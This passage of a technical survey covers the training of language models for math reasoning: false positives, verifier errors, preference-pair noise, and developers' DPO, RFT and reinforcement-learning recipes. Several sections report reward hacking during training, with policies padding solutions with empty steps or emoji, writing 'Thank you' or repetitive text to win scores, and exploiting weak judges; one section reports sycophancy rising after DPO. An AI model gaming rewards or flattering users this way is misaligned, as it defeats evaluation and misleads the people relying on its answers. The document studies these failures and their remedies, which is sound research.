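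The false-positive rate is the share of accepted solutions whose reasoning is wrong. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) put it at about 8% for a 62-billion-parameter model on MATH, and at 30% on the hardest problems. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that the rate falls as models become more accurate, but levels off at about 20%. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to judge solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flaws in 26% of those with correct final answers.

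Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, checked solutions by hand for false positives, which reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. Drawing more samples did not remove them, and they were more common on harder problems. Specialisation in mathematics mattered more than model size, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had a lower false positive rate than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which more often skipped steps and made unjustified assumptions.

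The estimates also depend on the judge. *Mining or Synthesis?* grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected response. Human experts and two language models then judged a sample of the accepted ones:

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
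| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The better of the two language models found only about half as many false positives as the experts did, so the rates from automatic judges, including the 26% from Claude, may be too low.

Some false positives may come from remembered answers. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a "miracle step" as a sudden jump to the right result without a valid derivation. They asked a four-billion-parameter model for the final answer alone and collected its 64 most likely attempts. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other false positives. The difference suggests memorisation, although the model could also have narrowed down the answer from clues in the problem.

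### What happens to a false positive in training

RFT trains the model on false positives as well as sound solutions. Setlur and colleagues' experiment with inserted steps showed that this can do harm, but removing flawed solutions can also do harm. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) tested this on multiple-choice questions about dates, using a larger model's solutions to train smaller ones. Of the solutions with the right answer, 28% had wrong reasoning. Removing these by hand made the trained models 5 to 11% less accurate, because it left fewer examples. With equal numbers of examples, models trained on the hand-checked solutions did 5 to 8% better than those trained on unfiltered ones. Strict filtering therefore helps only if sound replacements are available, and these are scarcest on hard problems, where false positives are most common.

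Repeated training can make a shortcut more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses when training raises the reward from an imperfect checker while true correctness falls. Suppose that 5% of a model's responses to a problem are sound, 60% reach the right answer by one faulty shortcut, and 35% are wrong. If each group is treated as a single response with its own logit, one average policy-gradient update of size 1 raises the share that the checker accepts from 65% to 74% but lowers the sound share from 5.0% to 4.8%. The shortcut gains so much probability that some of it comes from the sound solution. If 30% of responses had been sound and 10% had used the shortcut, both shares would have grown.

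One round of RFT on the same responses trains the model towards the original mixture with the incorrect responses removed, in which 7.7% of responses are sound and 92.3% use the shortcut, so it preserves the imbalance without making it worse. Online training on correct responses alone has the same average update as reinforcement learning on both correct and incorrect responses, so it can also amplify the shortcut. In this example, the risk comes from repeatedly sampling and rewarding the model's own responses, whether or not training also penalises the incorrect ones.

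Preference pairs have a related problem when researchers sample many responses to find a correct one. *Mining or Synthesis?* ran several rounds of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different numbers of samples per problem. Going from 2 to 16 samples increased the number of pairs from 5,246 to 16,241, but average accuracy on five math tests fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. The additional pairs came from problems the model rarely solved, where false positives are common. The paper also shows that learning a rare solution requires a larger change to the policy, so false positives may not explain the whole decline.

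The paper's alternative, PACE, draws two responses. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of them with the right answer and has it write a correction. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model can reach the right answer from the remaining reasoning. The corrected solution becomes the chosen side of a pair, and the original error becomes the rejected side. PACE reached 22.2% accuracy, within the reported variation for plain DPO with two samples. Passing the filter doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound, because a model that has memorized the answer may reach it from a faulty argument.

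### Filtering false positives and rewarding sound reasoning

Ye and colleagues used a process reward model to choose which responses GRPO trains on. Their method, PROF, draws more responses than it needs, ranks the correct ones by average step score, and keeps the highest-scoring ones, balanced with incorrect responses. One version also discards the incorrect responses whose steps score highest. Like AceMath's selection rule, this may prevent training against correct solutions that were marked wrong, but it also removes near-miss errors.

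When Ye and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. The flawed share of the remaining responses fell from 26% to about 18%, but the filter also discarded about 44% of the sound responses. They still report that PROF improved accuracy by almost two points more than the baseline did with the same amount of compute.

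Mang and colleagues replaced the answer checker's reward with a score for the whole argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, using either this score or the final answer as the reward. The table shows the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts:

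| Reward | Right final answer | Sound solution, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Marking scheme | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 in the solutions the researchers examined. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed derivations.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. With 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved if Gemini accepts just one faulty solution. Gemini also provided the marking schemes and the scores used to train the reward model, although a manual check found no bias towards the resulting policy. Of the accepted solutions that the reward model scored 10, 17.6% were false positives.

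### When the policy exploits a reward model

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation in a simulation with a known true reward and a learned approximation of it. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), raising the learned reward too far can lower the true one. In mathematics, the symptoms include repetition, very short solutions and reasoning that never solves the problem.

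Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, produced a severe case even though an answer checker also rewarded every correct answer. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and added either a reward model that scored the whole solution or one that scored each step. The table shows accuracy on MATH with greedy decoding:

| Reward | Accuracy |
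|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 24.90% |
| answer checker | 30.58% |
| checker and whole-solution score | 30.57% |
| checker and step scores, after one pass | 11.16% |
| checker and step scores, with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The whole-solution score made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the checker already determines. The step scores reduced accuracy to less than half the starting level. The policy learned to add short, empty steps, which eventually shrank to one word or an emoji. Each step still earned a small positive score, and in one response these scores added up to 146, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

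Gao and colleagues' two remedies remove the reward for extra steps. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

$$r_k' = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.7, for example, a good step scoring 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and an empty step scoring 0.20 gets −0.50. Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score, with special rules for the last two steps. In the sum of these differences, all the scores except the first cancel, so extra steps can't increase the total.

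Together, the two remedies prevented the collapse and raised the result to 0.86 points above the checker alone. The gain over the starting model was much smaller for stronger models, at only 0.08 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A length penalty was not a reliable substitute, because in tests on artificial solutions it could still leave a repetitive solution with a higher total than the correct one.

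### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace the problem to how reinforcement learning normally assigns credit, which is to give each step the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. Suppose a response has three planning steps followed by three faulty solution steps:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the lowest score |
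|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| Plan 2 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Plan 3 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Solution 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Solution 2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Solution 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

When training uses the sum of the step scores, it makes the first two planning steps more likely and every solution step less likely, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything. When training uses the lowest step score instead, every step up to and including the worst one receives the same penalty, and later steps receive none.

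The reward model in these experiments was strong by the usual tests. Using it to select the best of 1,024 solutions gave 62.6% accuracy on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. But when Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five math tests was about 30%, down from the starting model's 39.5%. Using the answer checker on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this.

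Training with the lowest score remained stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved model averaged 49.3%. But at update 270, the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it scored these outputs highly without information about whether a solution would follow. Using the checker on a tenth of the problems prevented this second failure.

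This combination averaged 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training with the checker alone on all the problems. Most of the lead comes from AMC 2023, where it solved nine more of the 40 problems. Without that test, the lead is 0.6 points. The combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with two other starting models. The more reliable finding is that a small share of checked answers can stabilise training if the step scores can't accumulate.

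Training can fail even with a checker. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At update 361, the checker began to accept some long and highly repetitive responses because their final answers were right. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then gave such responses no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition detector missed.

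A stronger judge can reduce reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies in medicine and science on scores from a judge model, then had stronger models check the requirements that the judge newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the stronger models rejected about 39% of these at first and about 64% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21%. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at update 200, while the other was still improving at the last checkpoint.

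### Do harder incorrect responses make a reward model safer?

Cheng and colleagues say the reward model fails to detect repetition because its training data lacked repetitive responses. Adding them might help, but the researchers did not test this. Doing so would probably not fix the high scores for "Thank you", which come from the way the model processes a response. Both kinds of response are also very different from the near-miss negatives that researchers usually mean when they recommend harder training examples.

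The closest evidence in mathematics comes from Juneja and colleagues, who trained a reward model on errors written to fool it and got a more accurate policy by using it. But they compared only final accuracy, which doesn't show whether exploitation of the reward model began later or did less damage. Their reward models also differed in more than the difficulty of the incorrect examples. Di and colleagues show only that a generator can exploit a reward model, including through small differences in its scores.

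*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has a more suitable design, although its task is explaining the decisions of rule-based policies written as code. It trains a four-billion-parameter model against seven deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scores every response, so exploitation is visible at each update. A mathematics version could compare reward models that differ only in their incorrect training examples. Without such a test, the claim that hard negatives protect against reward hacking is plausible but unconfirmed.

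### Correct solutions marked wrong

A checker's wrongful rejections affect easy problems most. Suppose that it recognises 90% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one:

| Model's true success rate | Share of rejected responses that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |

At a success rate of 90%, nearly half of the responses labelled incorrect have the right answer. RFT only discards these responses, while DPO and GRPO make them less likely. A reward model learns to give them low scores, so it can also score correct responses to new problems too low.

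When a checker wrongly rejects a correct solution, the resulting preference pair usually contains two correct solutions. If the checker accepts a fraction and rejects its decimal equivalent, DPO trains the model to prefer fractions. The model learns a format but nothing about solving the problem, as with pairs that differ mainly in length.

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a way to remove doubtful labels when training a reward model that explains its judgement in writing. The researchers generate several judgements of each solution and use the solution only if more than half agree with the checker. This can catch wrongful rejections and false positives, but only if the model writing the judgements recognises the checker's mistake.

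### Pairs in the wrong order

A worse error occurs when the chosen response is wrong and the rejected one is right. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, analyses these reversed pairs. The DPO update for a pair is

$$u = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin, or $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios. At the start of training, the margin is zero in either order. Swapping the responses therefore changes only the sign of the bracket, and the reversed pair gives exactly the opposite update.

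Now suppose that all pairs would give the same update if labelled correctly, and that a share $\rho$ of them are reversed at random. The expected update is

$$(1-\rho)\,g - \rho\,g = (1-2\rho)\,g$$

If 10% of preference pairs are reversed, they cancel out an equal number of correct pairs and leave 80% of the signal, while reversing 50% leaves no signal at all.

Reversed pairs gain influence during DPO training because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled. Once the policy favours the correct response by a margin of $m$, a reversed pair's update is $e^m$ times as large as a correctly ordered pair's. This factor is 1.6 at a margin of 0.5 and 20 at a margin of 3. If 10% of pairs are reversed, the opposing updates cancel out at a margin of about 2.2. In this idealised case, the errors slow learning and limit the final margin, but the policy still learns the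 right order.

An answer checker rarely reverses a preference pair, because it would have to accept a wrong answer and reject a right one. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong and 9% of rejected ones are right, only about one pair in a thousand is reversed. Reversals are much more common when a language model ranks responses without knowing the answer. Lin tested this with three models that can read images and two versions of Gemini as judges. For each question, the judge scored four responses, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the pair.

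On MathVista, a set of math problems with images, this worked well. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the questions used in training and from 65.0% to 73.0% on new ones. On MMMU, which has college-level questions in many subjects, the gain did not carry over. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six combinations of model and judge:

| Pairs | Training questions | New questions |
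|---|---|---|
| Ranked by the judge | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Only those with a high-scoring chosen response | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| Ranked using the known answers | +6.7 | +0.8 |

On new questions, correct labels gave a result 2.2 points better than the judge's labels did. But even correct labels helped little on these questions, so label errors explain only part of the weak transfer from training questions to new ones.

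Lin's filter keeps a pair only if the judge gives the chosen response a score of at least 0.9. In one combination, this reduced reversed pairs from 12.0% to 4.6% and raised the share of correct chosen responses from 41% to 64%. Most of the faulty pairs had therefore contained two wrong responses rather than a reversal. Filtering by the gap between the two scores worked less well, because a large gap doesn't mean the higher-scoring response is right.

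In the same combination, the measured updates had a cosine similarity to the correct update of only 0.29 before filtering and 0.42 afterwards. Random reversals would shrink the average update without changing its direction, so the similarity would stay at 1. The judge's errors were therefore also pushing the model in other directions, which a larger learning rate can't correct.

Lin also compared DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, using three training runs of one model. On new MMMU questions, the starting model scored 51.4%, and DPO on all the judge's pairs lowered this to 50.5%. With filtered pairs, fine-tuning on the chosen responses gave 53.1% and DPO gave 54.0%. The rejected responses added 0.9 points, only slightly more than the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't include fine-tuning on the unfiltered chosen responses, so it doesn't show whether leaving out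 the rejected ones would have prevented the drop to 50.5%.

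## What developers of released models report doing

Technical reports show which methods developers chose for the models they released. They are weaker evidence of why those models improved, because a new training stage usually changes the dataset, loss and learning rate together. Developers also seldom publish failed trials, and few retrain a model with one stage left out. If a model scores higher after a stage that uses incorrect responses, the stage helped, but the incorrect responses may not be the reason.

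### Reusing a teacher's rejected solutions

At Microsoft, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, trained a math model with 3.8 billion parameters. (They are not the group that developed REDI, though both took their solutions from DeepSeek-R1.) They collected about 10 million solutions to 1.6 million problems, partly from public datasets. A program checked the final answers, and GPT-4o-mini rechecked the ones that the program rejected, which matters more when a later stage penalises them. Training had four stages:

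1. Train on the correct solutions by next-token prediction until accuracy on validation data stops rising.
2. Fine-tune on a smaller set of correct solutions to harder problems.
3. Run DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using problems at high-school level or above.
4. Run GRPO with a reward of +1 or −1 for the final answer.

| After stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
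| none (Phi-4-Mini) | 10.0% | 71.8% | 36.9% |
| 1, correct solutions | 30.0% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| 2, selected correct solutions | 43.3% | 89.3% | 48.3% |
| 3, DPO | 50.0% | 93.6% | 49.0% |
| 4, reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

On MATH-500, the two stages of training on correct solutions account for 17.5 of the 22.8 points gained, and DPO for 4.3. On AIME, DPO's gain equals two of the exam's 30 problems. The Microsoft team didn't test a third supervised stage on the chosen solutions alone, so some of DPO's gain may come from further training. Stage 2 added 6.4 points on MATH-500 even though accuracy had levelled off in stage 1.

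They added the DPO stage because they thought rejected solutions might still have value, especially those that differ only slightly from correct ones. But the selection rule they describe is based on how difficult the problem is, not how similar the two solutions are. They also credit DPO with a large rise in pass@k on AIME 2024, but they measure it against the base model, so it includes the effect of both supervised stages.

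To keep training stable in the reinforcement learning stage, the team kept every correct response and an equal number of incorrect ones, drawn at random. On hard problems, they needed up to 128 samples to get one correct response. GRPO's positive and negative scores cancel out with or without this balancing, but in a group of 128, a single correct response would score about +11.3 and each incorrect one about −0.09. With one of each, the scores are +1 and −1. Balancing therefore discards 126 of the 127 incorrect responses in this case, although the recipe was designed to reuse them. Training was more stable than with DAPO, but the team also changed the temperature and the choice of problems.

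### A report that removes stages

Meta's Llama 3 (2024) went through several rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, which added reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a last stage. The institute's Olmo 3 also uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports, however, that most recent projects to build reasoning models had left out preference training.

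Olmo 3's developers took the chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, following the delta learning hypothesis. They did not check that the rejected responses were wrong. Qwen3-32B solves 80.3% of AIME 2024 problems, and Qwen3-0.6B solves 11.2%. If their successes were independent, 71% of pairs on problems of that difficulty would have a correct chosen response and an incorrect rejected one, and 2% would have the reverse.

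The developers then compared DPO on the pairs with further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Both started from the same seven-billion-parameter model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 71.0% | 58.8% | 70.3% |
| then fine-tuning on chosen responses | 61.0% | 52.8% | 64.5% |
| then DPO on pairs | 75.7% | 66.3% | 72.9% |

Fine-tuning the model to imitate the chosen responses made it worse, but using DPO to contrast them with poorer responses made it better. This is the clearest evidence in these reports that training on rejected responses can help. It comes from a model that had already learned from better solutions than Qwen3-32B's, which the developers say is why imitation made it worse. The rejected responses came from a weaker model and were not selected by an answer checker, though most are probably incorrect on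 hard problems.

In a second comparison, they left out DPO, reinforcement learning or both:

| Stages | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| with DPO | 74.6% | 62.7% | 72.7% |
| with reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| with both | 73.2% | 64.2% | 74.1% |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the two stages seem to teach mostly different things. These scores come from single evaluation runs, and on AIME 2024 the model with DPO alone did best. DPO lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 77.9% to 75.9%, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 82.8%.

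Training on preference pairs can have side effects that math tests don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Pairs ranked by a GPT model raised the rate less than pairs that combined a response from a strong model with one from a weak model.

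### Pairs that a judge ranks

Four reports from 2026 describe training a model on preference pairs in which another language model or a reward model decided which response to reject: *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, *CantoneseLLM v2*, *Thomson* and *Index SLM Technical Report*.

| Model | Source of responses | Rejected response | Ranked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 | four from the model itself | lowest score | gpt-oss-120b |
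| CantoneseLLM v2 | four from the model itself | lowest score | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Thomson | several other models, and the model itself | second best, or the model's own if it ranks third or lower | a judge with a reference answer |
| Index SLM | sampled responses to writing prompts | lower score | in-house reward model |

The rejected response in these pairs may be correct. Thomson's second-best response could be a sound solution that the judge rated slightly lower. LLM-jp-4's developers required a score gap of at least 2 on a ten-point scale and a top score above 6. This makes the rejected response more likely to have a real fault, but they did not require its answer to be wrong.

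Developers' rules on response length conflict. LLM-jp-4's developers dropped a pair if one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that DPO would not teach the model to favor a particular length. CantoneseLLM v2's developers required the chosen response to have the longer final answer, which does teach the model to write longer answers, along with whatever else the judge rewarded. They got 12,204 pairs for their eight-billion-parameter model from about 60,850 prompts, or about one pair for every five prompts.

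LLM-jp-4 had no reinforcement learning stage, so DPO was its only training on poorer responses. Its Japanese school mathematics problems yielded 2,251 pairs for the smaller of its two models when it reasoned briefly and 478 when it reasoned at length. For the larger model, the counts were 1,328 and 324. The counts were probably lower with longer reasoning and the larger model because a model that reasons better gets more of these problems right every time. The limit on length differences may also have removed some pairs.

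*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning on formal reasoning, where a program can check the argument. With four billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the supervised version solved another 8. DPO mainly improved reliability. With 27 billion parameters, it raised the share of responses that passed the check by 4.6 points, but the model solved only seven new problems. Continued supervised training also improved three of four measures, so part of DPO's gain may again come from training for longer.

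All of these developers pair whole responses, despite the evidence that step-level pairs need less data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends step-level pairs for an agent that operates web pages. It pairs two actions, one that passed a checker and one that failed, from attempts that reached the same page and then diverged. Attempts on the same website often pass through identical pages, so finding these pairs takes no extra sampling, unlike finding a faulty step in a math solution.

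### RFT between two rounds of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with both reinforcement learning and RFT, which experiments usually treat as competitors. The developers first fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand worked examples and trained it with GRPO. They then sampled several solutions per problem from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 correct ones for fine-tuning, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. After that, they ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

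*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the fine-tuning on these examples started again from the original base model. That model therefore had to learn from correct solutions alone what the earlier checkpoint had learned in the first round of GRPO.

| After stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Aider-Polyglot (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First examples | 59.0% | 94.2% | 6.7% | 50.1% |
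| First reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 95.9% | 25.6% | 55.8% |
| RFT, from the base model | 78.1% | 95.4% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 97.3% | 53.3% | 87.6% |

RFT maintained mathematics performance and clearly improved programming, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the added general and software data. The incorrect responses still affected the results indirectly, because GRPO had used them to train the model that wrote the 600,000 solutions. The table can't show whether more GRPO would have done as well, since the developers also introduced new problems at the RFT stage. No rule could check the answers to some of these problems, so DeepSeek-V3 compared those answers with reference answers.

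DeepSeek-R1's developers said they fine-tuned it on filtered solutions so that it would also write well and produce readable solutions. They removed solutions that mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs. Mathematics alone would not have required this fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning without supervised examples, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 and beat the finished DeepSeek-R1 on a Chinese olympiad by 88.1% to 78.8%.

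*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model from Tencent that reasons about images for robots. Its developers used rejection-sampling fine-tuning mainly because they considered reinforcement learning a resource-intensive way to produce reasoning on a large scale. After a first round of GRPO, they sampled four responses to each question and kept those with a correct answer and coherent reasoning, favouring questions on which the retained responses agreed. This gave about a million examples. With only four samples per question, many of the hardest questions probably yielded no examples.

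The developers, too, restarted from the pre-trained model, arguing that continuing from the GRPO model would have carried over the narrow range of responses it had at the end of training. Their argument matches the loss of variety that experiments found after long reinforcement learning, and it suggests that a fresh start with RFT could restore some of that variety. Comparing pass@k before and after the RFT stage would show whether it does. In the second round of reinforcement learning, the developers trained two specialists, one for tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and one for tasks with right or wrong answers, and then merged them.

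Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow DeepSeek-R1's recipe. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a looser version of that recipe, which added successful solutions from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the supervised training data.

### The recurring order and the reasons for it

Ten of these models follow the same broad order: supervised fine-tuning first, then training that contrasts better responses with poorer ones. Seven use DPO for the contrast: Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, Tülu 3, Olmo 3, LLM-jp-4, CantoneseLLM v2, Index SLM and Sequent-Prover. The first three also use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 and Mellum 2 (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026) go from supervised training to reinforcement learning without DPO. Their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent experiments would be, because developers copy one another.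 Tencent's Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 team cites DeepSeek's method as the one it followed, and Olmo 3 inherits much of Tülu 3's recipe.

Developers usually say they use preference pairs to improve accuracy or the quality of the writing, though Thomson's developers used them to restore abilities, including mathematics, that earlier training had weakened. The reason given for RFT after reinforcement learning is breadth in one case and saving computation in the other. Guo and colleagues also plan to use rejection sampling for software tasks, where slow tests make reinforcement learning inefficient. For Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter model, generating responses during reinforcement learning took about 14 times as much computation as training on them.

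Several developers chose how to label and weight responses to keep training stable. Mellum 2's developers avoided a reward model because its errors could dominate the updates. They were able to do without one because a program could check every training problem. DeepSeek-R1's developers used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer use could lead to reward hacking. Index SLM's developers used DPO for writing, safety and following instructions, and found that it helped most where people can tell a better response from a worse one but can't list all the good ones. Math problems with known answers are the opposite case. Among the DPO recipes above whose pairs include math problems, only Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning's rejects responses based on the final answer alone.
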